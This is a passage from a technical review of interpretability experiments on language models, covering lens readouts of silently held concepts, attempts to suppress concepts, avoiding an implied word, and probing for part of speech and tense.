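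For counting, Gurnee and colleagues used a different score, called precision. They took the readouts that ranked a number first and calculated the share in which that number was the true width of the line. A 41 for a line of 40 characters counts as a miss, but precision does not penalise a model for rarely showing a number.

Without an instruction, the target almost never appeared in any of the tasks. With an instruction to think about the target, it appeared in a substantial fraction of trials and tended to appear more often in larger models. With an instruction to ignore it, the rate was much lower but still above zero.

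### What a mention does without an instruction

Gurnee and colleagues then added two more conditions, whose results considerably weaken that conclusion. In one condition, the prompt mentions the target without giving any instruction about it, and in the other, it tells the model not to think about the target. They wrote five to eight phrasings for each condition. The table gives the results for categories and sums.

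| Condition | What the prompt contains | How often the target appears |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | Neither the target nor a request about it | Almost never |
| Mention | The target, with no request about it | On most trials |
| Focus | "Concentrate on X while you write" | Somewhat more often than after a mention |
| Don't think | "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as after a mention |
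| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Well below the mention rate in every model |

Neither of the prompts in the first two rows asks the model to think about anything, but only one includes the target, and their rates are far apart. Gurnee and colleagues take the near-zero rate without an instruction as confirmation that the context alone does not bring the target into the lens. But the target usually appears when the context includes it, so their conclusion holds only for contexts that leave it out.

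Comparing "focus" with "no instruction" therefore changes two things at once. If $p$ is the share of trials with a hit, the difference splits into two parts:

$$p_{\text{focus}} - p_{\text{none}} = (p_{\text{mention}} - p_{\text{none}}) + (p_{\text{focus}} - p_{\text{mention}}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of naming the target, and the second is the effect of asking the model to concentrate on it. For categories and sums, nearly all of the difference is in the first bracket. So when a target appears in the lens after the model is told to think about it, that is weak evidence that the model followed the instruction, because naming the target would probably have been enough to make it appear.

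The order could still have a large effect on the activations, because the scoring rule compresses differences near the top of the scale. Suppose the target has a 20% chance of ranking first at each of ten tokens after a mention, and a 50% chance after an order to focus, independently at each token. The rule would then give hits on $1-0.8^{10}=89\%$ of trials for the mention and $1-0.5^{10}=99.9\%$ for the order. The target would rank first two and a half times as often after the order, but the hit rate would be only about 11 percentage points higher. Checking whether something like this happened would require the number of tokens on which the target ranked first, or its strength on each.

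In Lindsey's control prompt, the user is the one who might think about X. Because Lindsey averaged over all the tokens, this control suggests that there is a real effect for such a measure to find.

The "ignore" condition is the best evidence for modulation in the phrasing study. Its prompts contain the target, as the mention prompts do, but the target appeared much less often, so reading the word cannot explain the difference. This test therefore supports the claim that instructions can lower a concept's presence better than the claim that they can raise it. The lowering also depends on wording, since an outright prohibition had almost no effect. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model can reduce a concept's presence when the prompt presents it as irrelevant, but not when the prompt forbids it.

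The counting task followed a different pattern in every condition. A request to count the characters in a line doesn't contain the answer, so a correct number can't be an echo of the prompt. But the results depend heavily on phrasing. With Opus 4.5, precision ranged from 14% to 56% across phrasings of the same instruction, which included the direct "count the characters" and the more roundabout "figure out the column number". Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this task is harder than the other two, both to perform and to specify. Models also track line width in ordinary writing, so they may already be keeping a count without the instruction. The near-zero rate without an instruction indicates only that the number does not normally reach the top of the lens.

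### Two silent tasks at once

If the J-space has limited room, two silent tasks might interfere with each other. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with the same copying protocol. In one version, the model had to concentrate on two unrelated concepts, citrus fruits and farm animals. In the other, it had to concentrate on citrus fruits and evaluate 3² − 2.

With two concepts, the list at the token "ook" alternated between words for fruit and words for farm animals, and neither kind appeared at the later token "on". With one concept and a sum, the fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer to the sum appeared at "on".

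To see whether this was typical, they took the tokens where one task had a word in the top ten and calculated how often the other task did too. Two tasks that are each present half the time will often coincide by chance, so as a control they measured the second task's presence in a different prompt that gave only that task. They also checked whether each task's content reached the top five anywhere in the response.

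Two concepts shared tokens at a rate of 0.46, against 0.53 in the control. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the concepts appear independently of each other. A concept and a sum shared tokens at a rate of only 0.09, against 0.29 in the control. The answer to the sum appeared somewhere in the response in 95% of trials when the sum was the only task and in 72% when the model also had to think about a concept, the largest decline for any task.

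Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that a calculation excludes other content from the tokens it occupies. The example with "ook" and "on" looks like that, but the averages could also reflect a weaker answer when the model has something else to do. A weaker answer would coincide with the concept less often even if neither excluded the other. The fall from 95% to 72% may understate this weakening, since one appearance anywhere was enough. For ten independent tokens, 95% corresponds to a 26% chance at each token, and 72% to only 12%. Reducing an overlap of 0.29 in the same proportion gives about 0.13, not far from the measured 0.09. The estimate is crude, because neighbouring tokens are not independent and the two measurements use different cut-offs, but it suggests that a good part of the apparent exclusion could be a general loss of strength.

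Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, had Google's Gemma 3 27B solve algebra problems while thinking about one of 30 concepts. Across five levels of increasing difficulty, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 11%. The concept's strength declined slightly as the problems got harder, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change. Telling the model to think about a concept made no detectable difference to its accuracy at any level. The two kinds of work may have interfered less than in the copying experiment because the algebra was the visible task, so the model could write down its working instead of calculating silently.

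### Repeats on open models

Gurnee and colleagues tested only Claude models, whose weights are not public. The closest thing to an outside replication is the rest of the study by Kowalski and colleagues that Baldelli and colleagues mention. Kowalski and colleagues ran the copying task on 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters, released between 2024 and 2026. Each model copied 50 neutral sentences under instructions about ten concepts from Lindsey's list, including bread, denim and volcanoes. The researchers discarded copies that strayed too far from the original sentence.

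They built the concept vectors as Lindsey did but measured the projection instead of the cosine:

$$p = h \cdot \frac{c}{\lVert c\rVert} = \lVert h\rVert \cos(h,c).$$

The projection takes the length of the activation $h$ into account, whereas the cosine depends only on its direction. They averaged $p$ over the copied tokens and compared the result with that for a prompt without any instruction:

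$$d' = \frac{\bar p_{\text{think}} - \bar p_{\text{none}}}{\text{SD}(p_{\text{none}})}.$$

The denominator is the normal variation from one sentence to the next. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction raised the concept by 14 times that amount, and in most of the other models by more than five times. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models scored lowest, at 0.74 and 0.83. The score comes from whichever layer shows the largest effect, so it would be somewhat positive even if the instruction did nothing. These two values are therefore not good evidence of an effect.

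Under "do not think about X", the projection in nearly all the models was close to its level without any instruction, unlike in most of Lindsey's models. Part of this difference may come from the measure. In Gemma 3 27B, the cosine stayed above baseline in the later layers, as in Lindsey's results, but the activations were shorter, so the projection, which is the product of the cosine and the activation's length, was near baseline. Whether a model counts as having got rid of a concept can therefore depend on whether one measures the concept's share of the activation or its absolute size.

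Kowalski and colleagues also fitted a Jacobian lens to 13 of the models. For each concept, they picked the layer that responded most and checked whether the concept was in the lens's top ten. In nine models, the concept appeared there on 76 to 99% of the "think" trials. In eleven models, it appeared on fewer than 10% of the "do not think" trials. The two exceptions, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen 3.5 9B, were also the models in which the lens worked best on "think" trials. It worked worst in the Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS 20B.

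So the lens finds held concepts even when Anthropic neither built the model nor fitted the lens. The gap between the two instructions is also much larger than in the Claude models, where the target appeared about as often after a prohibition as after a mention. Both of Kowalski and colleagues' prompts contain the concept's name, so the name alone can't explain the gap.

It is not clear why Claude differs. The two groups worded the prohibition differently, and their scoring rules are hard to compare. Under one rule, the concept must rank first, but it can do so at any layer. Under the other, it can rank as low as tenth, but only one layer counts. Kowalski and colleagues also did not test a prompt that mentions the concept without an instruction, so it is unknown whether a mention has little effect on the copied tokens in the open models or has a large effect that "do not think" cancels. These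 possibilities imply quite different degrees of control by the models.

Another of their tests avoids this problem. They told the models to think about the concept "at intensity" 1, 2, 3 or 4 "out of 4". The four prompts differ only in that digit, so they name the concept equally often. In 11 of the 25 models, the rank correlation between the number in the prompt and the projection was above 0.9, where 1 means that all four levels are in the right order every time. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the steps, and it comes from each model's best layer. Still, it is difficult to see how reading the word could produce the right order. Instructions in words were less reliable than numbers. Mistral Small 3.1 represented a concept more weakly when told to "think intensely" about it than when told to "think" about it.

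The models could also control the timing of a concept to some extent. When the prompt asked for the concept only at the end of the sentence, the strength of its representation rose sharply over the last third. Requests for the beginning or the middle had weaker effects. The models could not confine a concept to punctuation marks, to adjectives or to a particular layer. The failure with layers is unsurprising, since nothing in ordinary text would teach a model to tell its layers apart.

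Larger models did not do better in this study, contrary to the trend that Gurnee and colleagues saw across three Claude sizes. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score on all the tests combined, and within most families the newer models scored lower. Kowalski and colleagues also tracked two models from the Olmo family, whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. Early in training, the two models' combined scores were between about 0.09 and 0.23. They reached about 0.38 by the end of training on ordinary text, and training as an assistant added only a few hundredths. Most of the ability therefore seems to come from learning to predict text.

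No published work seems to repeat the silent sums, the character counting or the "mention" and "ignore" conditions on an open text model. *J-Space* describes the citrus and 3² − 2 examples but does not rerun them.

### Where in the sentence the concept appears

In Lindsey's data, the strength of held concepts rose sharply at particular tokens without an obvious pattern. Kowalski and colleagues found a pattern when they sorted the tokens by part of speech and averaged over 20 models. Concepts were strongest on punctuation marks and determiners, such as "the" and "a", and weaker on nouns, verbs and other content words. Most models showed some effect on every type of token.

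Kowalski and colleagues think spare capacity explains this. At a content word, the model needs the activation to copy the sentence correctly. A comma or an article requires less information, which leaves room for something else. This guess is plausible, but they did not test it. It would also fit "ook", though for a different reason. "Ook" is part of a content word, but by then "edly" is practically certain, so the model has little left to compute.

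Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern with a separate tool, the oracle lens, for which they trained two additional models to describe the activations of Haiku 4.5 in short phrases. At most positions, the phrases were guesses at the upcoming text. At full stops, line breaks and similar boundaries, they often read like comments on the situation. For example, at the indentation before one line of faulty code, the phrase named the error that the code would cause, while the model was about to write an ordinary return statement. Nobody had told the model to hold anything in mind. Models may commonly use tokens with little content to represent things that the current word doesn't require.

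### Pictures from the copied tokens

All these readouts depend on words, either through the vocabulary or through vectors derived from prompts such as "Tell me about bread". *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) used pictures instead. It studied unified models, which generate both text and images, so the image generator can use vectors that the model computed while processing text. Its method, the V-lens, has the model generate an image from the vector of a single text token.

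First they run the model on a text and record the vector $h$ of one token at layer $\ell$. Then they give the same model a separate request, "a photo of a thing". At a fixed layer $R$, they replace the vector for "thing" with

$$v = \mu_R + s_R\,\frac{D(h-\mu_\ell)}{\lVert D(h-\mu_\ell)\rVert}.$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_R$ are the average vectors at the two layers. The matrix $D$ rescales each coordinate to its usual spread at layer $R$, and $s_R$ is the usual distance of a vector from the average there. The resulting vector keeps what is distinctive about the token but has a size and position that are normal for layer $R$. The averages come from unrelated text, so the method needs no training on pictures. The drawing request does not include the original prompt, so if the picture shows a bicycle, that information must have come from the vector.

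Braun and colleagues tested two models, Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0. They started with single examples, then ran a larger search using a procedure they had fixed before drawing any pictures. There were 14 neutral sentences to copy, with 12 objects to think about for Show-o2 and 8 for HunyuanImage-3.0. They read every token of each accepted copy at layers 24, 25 and 26, and drew each reading up to three times from different random starting points. Three other AI models judged the pictures by choosing among a few possible answers. A reading was a success if at least two of its pictures showed the right object according to at least two judges. In an earlier test on labelled pictures, the three judges together were right in 146 of 156 cases.

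In one example, Show-o2 was told to think about a bicycle while copying a sentence. The vector for the word "the" in its copy produced a bicycle all three times, but never when the model was told to think about a rose or given no such instruction. Across the whole search, 97 of Show-o2's 105 successes were at "the", and 12 of HunyuanImage-3.0's 13 were at the final full stop. Kowalski and colleagues also found concepts to be strongest at these kinds of token, though they used different models and a different method. As a check, Braun and colleagues repeated the readings for the same sentences with no instruction and with a different object, and the original object almost never appeared.

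HunyuanImage-3.0 often rewrote the sentence instead of copying it, and only 46 of its 112 attempts were close enough to keep. If those copies had about ten tokens each, the three layers would give roughly 1,400 readings. The held concept was visible in 13 of them, or about one in a hundred. The method shows only what the generator can draw from a vector it doesn't normally receive, and Braun and colleagues warn that a concept can be present without appearing in the picture. They have not established that the V-lens can read numbers or abstract ideas, so it would be of little use for the silent sums.

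Reading the same vector as a picture and as words can also give different results. Braun and colleagues asked several unified models up to 16 questions each, such as which continent the biggest land animal lives on. From the last word of the description ("animal"), the V-lens produced a picture of the unnamed object in at least two thirds of the questions for every model. The J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens ranked the object among their top ten words in at most four questions per model. This comparison puts the word-based lenses at a disadvantage, because the readings for some models came from the first third of the layers, where the J-lens shows mostly noise in Claude as well.

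For the copying task, the pictures are good evidence that a held object can be present on an unrelated token, and that this doesn't depend on the J-lens or on a vector for the object's name. They are weaker evidence about the role of the instruction. Neither check has the original object in the prompt, so both resemble Gurnee and colleagues' condition without an instruction, in which the target almost never appeared. A prompt that mentions a bicycle without giving an instruction about it might also make Show-o2 draw one.

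## Experiments on keeping a concept out

Telling a language model not to think about something has only a limited effect. Most of the models Lindsey tested still represented the forbidden word above baseline, and in the phrasing study the target appeared in the Claude models' lens about as often after a flat prohibition as after a bare mention. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the "white bear" effect in people, but the human finding is narrower than commonly assumed, and only part of it has a counterpart in the experiments on models.

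### The white-bear experiment

In 1863, Dostoyevsky wrote about trying not to think of a white bear. The psychologist Daniel Wegner read the passage and decided to test it on students, as Scientific American's *Of polar bears and consciousness* recounts. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) had students say aloud whatever went through their minds for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and ring a bell if they thought of it anyway. The students kept mentioning the bear and ringing the bell. Harvard University's *Thought Suppression* gives the usual rate of mentions as about one a minute.

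The same people were then told to think about the bear for five minutes. They thought of it significantly more often than people who had been told to think about it from the start. Psychologists call this increase the rebound.

Wegner later explained the effect with a theory of two processes. Simply Psychology's *Ironic Process Theory* describes a deliberate process that looks for other things to think about and an automatic one that checks whether the unwanted thought has returned. Checking for a white bear requires some representation of one, so the check can itself bring the thought back.

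Many later studies have found a rebound, but people often overstate the original result. The textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation* points out that the rebound in the 1987 data occurs only in the second period, and that people can suppress a thought for a short time. People who tried to avoid a thought did not get rid of it completely, and they had it more often afterwards, but the experiment did not find that they had it more often during the attempt.

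### How far the comparison holds

Gurnee and colleagues describe the white-bear effect as thinking about something more when told not to than when given no instruction. The 1987 experiment instead compared people told not to think about a white bear with people told to think about one. The Claude models fit the description, but only because a prohibition has to name what it forbids. They therefore fail to suppress the concept, but show no sign that forbidding it strengthens it more than naming it does.

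In a study of dreams published in 2004, Wegner and others found that people told to suppress thoughts of a particular person dreamt about that person more than people told to think about them or merely to mention them. Suppression therefore had an effect beyond that of a mention, which the lens results for "don't think" do not show.

Forbidding a concept doesn't get rid of it, and this is the part of the comparison that holds up best. In a model, the concept can persist internally even if it never appears in the output. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* reports that prohibited concepts remained highly recoverable from the hidden states of several transformer models. This shows that the models encoded the concepts, but not that they could report or use them.

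The causes may be quite different in people and models. Human working memory degrades within seconds, as Gurnee and colleagues note, so a thought that keeps returning over five minutes needs an explanation such as Wegner's monitoring process. For a model, the words "white bear" remain in the prompt, where attention heads can keep attending to them, and this would be enough to keep the concept active without a monitoring process.

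The copying experiments also have no equivalent of the second five minutes. To look for a rebound, researchers could tell a model not to think about a word while it copies one sentence, then tell it to think about that word while it copies a second. They would compare the word's strength in the second sentence with its strength in a model told to think about it throughout. Both prompts would need to contain the word equally often, because extra mentions could look like a rebound.

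### Words for failure in the lens

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues examined what else enters the J-space when a model tries to keep a concept out. They compared a Claude model post-trained to act as an assistant with its base model, which was trained only to predict text. Both models had to copy a fixed sentence while either thinking or not thinking about a named concept.

In the main example, the forbidden concept was the Golden Gate Bridge and the sentence was the one about the crooked painting. The base model's lens list contained "golden" and otherwise only general words about thought, such as "thinking" and "thoughts". The post-trained model's list contained "bridge" and "damn".

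They repeated the test with 40 concepts, 30 of them famous named entities and 10 common nouns. Both models copied the sentence perfectly in every trial. The table shows how often each kind of word reached the top five of the lens on at least one copied token, at any layer from 38 to 92.

| Word in the lens | Post-trained model, "don't think" | Base model, "don't think" | Both models, "think" |
|---|---|---|---|
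| The named concept | Nearly every trial | Nearly every trial | Nearly every trial |
| A word beginning with "fail" | 93% | 17% | Never |
| "damn" | 82% | 30% | Never |

These prompts, unlike the "ignore" prompts, hardly ever succeeded in suppressing the concept (first row). The base model failed in the same way, so the failure doesn't depend on assistant training.

The difference between the models in the other two rows is too large to be due to chance. If each concept supplied one trial per condition, the 95% confidence interval for failure words is roughly 80 to 97% in the post-trained model and 9 to 32% in the base model. For "damn", the intervals are about 68 to 91% and 18 to 45%. The "never" result is zero out of 40, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

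As in the earlier trials, one appearance anywhere in the sentence is enough to count, so a rate of 93% doesn't mean that the model represents failure throughout the sentence.

The choice of words could also favour the post-trained model. The count includes only "damn" and words beginning with "fail", so if the base model tends to represent failure with "oops" or "impossible", the count would miss it. Repeating the comparison with a broad list of failure words, fixed before anyone looks at the readouts, would show whether the gap concerns failure in general or only these particular words.

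### Registering a failure or reacting to the instruction

Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret the words as a trace of metacognition, meaning the J-space contains an assessment of the Assistant's own thinking. On this reading, the post-trained model represents the bridge despite being told to keep it out, and also represents its failure to do so. They call this example more speculative than their two other examples of self-monitoring, which involve role play and answers that go against the model's preferences.

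The researchers caution that the words may come from the instruction and have nothing to do with the failure. They say this clearly where they report the experiment but are less careful elsewhere. In the introduction, they write that "damn" surfaces when the model fails to suppress a thought, which reads as though they had established the connection.

The data can't separate the two explanations because nearly every attempt at suppression failed. For failure words in the post-trained model, the known and unknown rates are

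$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{words}\mid \text{think, concept present}) &\approx 0,\\
P(\text{words}\mid \text{don't think, concept present}) &\approx 0.93,\\
P(\text{words}\mid \text{don't think, concept absent}) &= \;?
\end{aligned}
$$

The first rate shows that the concept's presence isn't enough to produce the words. The missing rate matters most because it would distinguish two explanations for them. It should be low if the model registers a failure, since there is no failure without the concept, and about as high as the second rate if the words are a reaction to the instruction.

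The model may well be reacting to the instruction. People often write about how hard it is not to think of something, so a model could associate such a request with failure, as it associates "shark" with "whale". The base model's rates of 17% and 30% would fit an association learned from ordinary text. Post-training could then strengthen that association, because it changes how the model processes requests. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, Gurnee and colleagues found "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the post-trained model's lens while it was still processing the message. At that point, the base model's lens showed only words such as "pain" and "feels". "Damn" could likewise be the Assistant's reaction to an awkward request.

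The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache attach more weight to the difference between the models. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), written with colleagues at Anthropic's invitation, they distinguish making information widely available within a system from monitoring the system's own states. They conclude that the base model already does the first but doesn't seem to do the second, and call this one of the original paper's most arresting results. They base this conclusion on the post-training experiments as a whole. The suppression experiment supports it only if the failure words depend on the failure.

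An intervention could decide this. Researchers would keep the prohibition in the prompt but remove the concept from the activations on the copied tokens, then check whether the failure words remain. The two explanations make different predictions:

| Instruction | Concept on the copied tokens | If the model registers failure | If it reacts to the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't think about X | X left alone | Words appear | Words appear |
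| Don't think about X | X removed | Words disappear | Words remain |
| Don't think about X | An unrelated concept removed | Words remain | Words remain |
| Don't think about X | X removed, then added back | Words return | Words remain |

The third row is a control for damage. Any change to the activations might push an easily displaced word like "damn" out of the top five, so its disappearance would count as evidence only if the word stayed there when an unrelated concept was removed.

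The result would be easier to interpret if failure words such as "damn" disappeared than if they stayed. "Golden Gate Bridge" consists of several tokens, so researchers would have to remove several J-lens vectors and probably those of close associates. Most of a concept's representation also tends to lie outside the J-space, and a model might detect the bridge from that part. "Damn" could then remain even though it was a response to a failure. Varying the strength of the concept would help. If the failure words became stronger as researchers added more of the forbidden concept, but not when they added the same amount of a different concept, it would be hard to argue that the words were a fixed reaction to the instruction.

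Researchers could run a simpler check without an intervention. If a prohibition succeeds on some trials and fails on others with the same wording, they could compare the two groups. The "ignore" prompts produce more successes, but they wouldn't be ideal because calling a concept irrelevant doesn't clearly give the model a task it can fail.

### Avoiding a word that the prompt implies

It is easier to test whether a model can avoid saying something than whether it can avoid thinking about it, as the copying task requires, because the model's answer shows only what it said. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model has to activate a concept internally to suppress it, which may make the word more likely. Wegner's monitoring process has the same problem. If the model does need the concept, removing it should make the model worse at avoiding the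 word.

Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of this in an experiment loosely based on a method from consciousness research. In the human version, researchers prime people with a response and ask them to give a different one. People can produce a primed response without being conscious of it, so if someone can deliberately avoid it, psychologists take that as a sign of conscious processing.

The model read sentences that imply a concept without naming it. For example, a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower implies France. In the naming condition, the model had to say which country the sentence describes. In the avoidance condition, it had to name a country that the sentence does *not* describe. The measure in both conditions was the probability that the model would answer "France".

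They kept only the 63 items that the model handled well in both conditions, giving the implied concept a probability of at least 0.85 when naming it and at most 0.15 when avoiding it. They then removed the concept's J-lens vector from either the early workspace layers (38 to 54) or the late ones (75 to 92) and let the model continue.

| Where they removed "France" | When the model should name it | When the model should avoid it |
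|---|---|---|
| Early workspace layers | Almost no change | Says "France" about five times as often |
| Late workspace layers | Says "France" less often | Says "France" even less often than before |

In the late layers, removing the vector makes the word less likely whatever the instruction was, as one would expect if the vector there represents an intention to say the word. In the early layers, the same concept seems to have a different function. The model does not need it to say "France", but uses it when it has to say something else.

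A simplified formula shows how this could work. Let $c$ be how strongly the clues in the sentence favour the answer "France", and let $x$ be the strength of the concept in the early workspace layers. Suppose the later layers calculate the score for "France" as

$$s = c - g\,x,$$

where $g$ is zero when the model should name the country and positive when it should avoid it. Removing the early concept sets $x$ to zero. When naming, the score is $c$ before and after, so nothing changes. When avoiding, it rises from $c-gx$ to $c$, and the model says "France" more often. Removing the vector in the late layers instead lowers $s$ itself, in both conditions.

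The formula also shows that avoidance can't depend entirely on the early J-lens vector. If it did, removing the vector would leave the score at $c$, and the model would say "France" as often as when naming, at least 85% of the time. But the failure rate started at no more than 15%, so even a fivefold increase would bring it to 75% at most, and a rate that started at 2% would reach only 10%. Some of the information about what to avoid must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps from the part of the concept outside the J-space. The instruction may also favour other countries directly, without suppressing France.

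Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the early representation is required for avoidance. It would be safer to say that it contributes to avoidance, because the model presumably still succeeds on many items without it.

The researchers chose items on which the model rarely failed, so almost any disturbance could have raised the failure rate. To test for this, they made a change of equal size that suppressed another concept from the same category, such as a different country. This had a slight effect in the same direction, but a significantly smaller one. The naming condition provides a second check. Its items started near the top of the scale, so general damage should have lowered their scores, but the scores hardly fell.

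There is still some doubt about what the model uses the early concept for. It may use it to suppress the word "France", as Gurnee and colleagues believe. Or it may use it to choose a contrasting country, so that without the concept it picks more or less freely and the clues make "France" more likely. The ranking of the other countries could help to separate these possibilities. If removing the concept mainly raised "France" and left that ranking unchanged, that would favour suppression. A reshuffled ranking would suggest that the model had lost the basis for its choice.

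On either account, a concept can help to keep its own name out of the answer. If a model answers "Japan" while "France" is active in its early workspace layers, the France concept is unspoken but still affects the answer. The copying task provides weaker evidence about the Golden Gate Bridge, because Gurnee and colleagues read the forbidden concept without testing whether removing it changed anything. Removing a concept to stop a model from saying a word can also have the opposite effect. When the model is told to avoid France, removing the concept in the late layers makes it less likely to say "France", but removing it in the early layers makes it more likely to.

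## Experiments on part of speech, tense and other properties of a text

A language model uses parts of speech in almost every sentence it writes but rarely needs to name them. To continue "The soup was very", it needs something in its activations that favours "hot" over "kitchen" or "ran", and it does this without any instruction. The word "adjective" is hardly ever the right next word unless the text is about grammar. By contrast, when a model is told to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the fruits are represented in its activations only because of the prompt, and the sentence doesn't depend on them.

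The same is true of tense, number (singular or plural), and the dialect and tone of a passage. Researchers had looked for such properties in language models long before the Jacobian lens, and by 2020 they were debating what finding them meant.

### The earlier debate about probes

Researchers usually studied these properties with a probe, a classifier trained to predict a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. If a simple probe succeeded, many researchers concluded that the model relied on that property. But a complex probe may work out the answer on its own. *Pareto Probing* (2020) describes simplicity as the accepted remedy and argues for weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

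Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that even a simple probe can find a property that a network doesn't need for its task. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense couldn't help tell the answers apart. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses. They then trained a probe to predict whether a new sentence's main verb was past or present from a network's vector for that sentence.

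In one network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after the past-tense training and 82.9% after the mixed training, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment also covered the grammatical number of the subject and of the object, and used four kinds of network. In all twelve comparisons, the two accuracies differed by at most 2.6 percentage points.

Much of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the same kind of network started with random vectors, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This helps explain the result, because the networks inherited information about tense and the task gave them no reason to discard it. It also limits what the result implies for a model like Claude, which learned to predict text of every kind and so needed tense constantly. For such a model, one can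 only ask whether a particular prompt requires the property.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing the information. They studied BERT, a Google model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear classifier with weights $W_1$ to read the part of speech from BERT's activations, then projected the activations onto the directions that this classifier ignores. A new classifier can often still find the property in what remains, so they repeated the step until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label:

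$$h' = P_k \cdots P_2 P_1 h,\qquad W_i P_i = 0.$$

BERT then predicted words from $h'$. Any large change to the activations might make these predictions worse, so the control was to remove the same number of random directions. Before the removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94% in every row of the table.

| Property removed | Accuracy of a probe for it | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
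|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 fine categories | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 coarse categories | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Whether a phrase ends here | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing information about part of speech made BERT's predictions worse. Removing phrase boundaries made them slightly better, even though a probe could read the boundaries fairly well. Elazar and colleagues removed the information just before the final prediction, and they suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties they tested, the probe's accuracy had almost no relation to how much removal harmed the predictions, though six is a small number for such a comparison.

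The starting accuracy is high because BERT could see the word it was predicting. With the word hidden, accuracy started at 57.0% and fell to 33.3% when the coarse part-of-speech categories were removed. Removing random directions instead lowered it only to 54.6%. So part of speech also matters when BERT can't see the word.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats this experiment and gets somewhat different numbers but the same overall result. It also proposes methods that should remove a property more precisely. Precision matters because removing the fine categories took out up to 585 directions from vectors of 768 numbers. The information BERT used was among those directions, but the experiment can't show what form it took. It can't distinguish between information that helps a model choose an adjective and information that would help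 it output the word "adjective".

### The same passage after two different questions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment on that separation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read one of two questions and then a short passage. One question asked for the next word of the passage. The other asked for the property that the word depends on, such as "What part of speech do you think the next word will be?" Gurnee and colleagues then applied the J-lens to every token of the passage and counted the positions where the property's name was among the top ten words. The passage was the same after both questions, so any difference on its tokens must come from the question.

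The model continued one passage with "unacceptable". When it was asked for the next word, neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared at any position in the passage. When it was asked for that word's part of speech, words for adjectives appeared at three positions, and it answered "adjective". The small number is unsurprising because the question concerns the word after the passage, and at most positions the text so far doesn't determine that word.

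Tense gave the same result. "Past" appeared when the model was asked when the events took place, but never when it only had to continue a passage in the past tense. Four further pairs covered British or American spelling, register (how formal the passage is), the number of an upcoming clause, and tone. In these, the property's name appeared at several positions when the question was about the property, but at few or none when the model only had to predict the next word.

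Gurnee and colleagues also report that the next word fitted the property in every case, so the model must have been using the property under both questions. This is convincing for dialect, where the model continued a British passage with "colour", but less so for number, where it continued a plural clause with "abstained". English past-tense verbs usually have the same form in the singular and plural, so "abstained" doesn't show whether the model used the number.

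The model leaves "adjective" unspoken only while reading the passage, and then writes it as the answer, whereas it never writes "orange" in the copying task. The J-lens may therefore just be picking up the coming answer on the passage's tokens. One way to keep the word unspoken throughout would be to ask for the first letter of the part of speech's name. Gurnee and colleagues did this with the number of characters in a line, and number words appeared in the lens although the model wrote only a letter.

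A simpler explanation could be that the phrase "part of speech" brings up "adjective" by association. If so, "noun" and "verb" should be about as prominent as "adjective", and "adjective" should also appear on a passage that calls for a noun. To test this, researchers would need to keep the question fixed and vary the passage, since varying the question on a fixed passage can't rule it out.

The six passages, one for each property, illustrate the effect but don't show how often it occurs. A word's vector could also be among the 25 or so active J-lens vectors and still miss the top-ten cutoff. The safest reading is that the name of a property isn't prominent when the model only needs to apply the property.

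### Imagining that a noun is a verb

Asking about a property might change how the model represents the whole text. For example, a model told to imagine that the JavaScript code it is about to read is Python might process all of the code as Python. The appearance of "Python" in the lens would then be just one effect of this general change.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this with 24 texts in each of four categories. They instructed the model to imagine that JavaScript code was Python, that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, that a noun was a verb, or that a lowercase word was in capitals. For each text, they also included a real example of the imagined property, such as Python code.

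They took two measurements on the tokens of each text. One was the strength of the property's name in the J-lens. The other was a probe for the property itself, from which they had removed everything the J-lens could read. For verbs, they started with the difference between the average activations on real verbs and on real nouns,

$$p = \bar h_{\text{verb}} - \bar h_{\text{noun}}.$$

They then found up to 25 J-lens vectors whose sum comes closest to $p$, and subtracted the projection $\Pi_S\,p$ of the probe onto the space that those vectors span:

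$$p_\perp = p - \Pi_S\,p.$$

The result is perpendicular to all of these vectors, so adding any amount of them to an activation $h$ doesn't change the new score $p_\perp \cdot h$.

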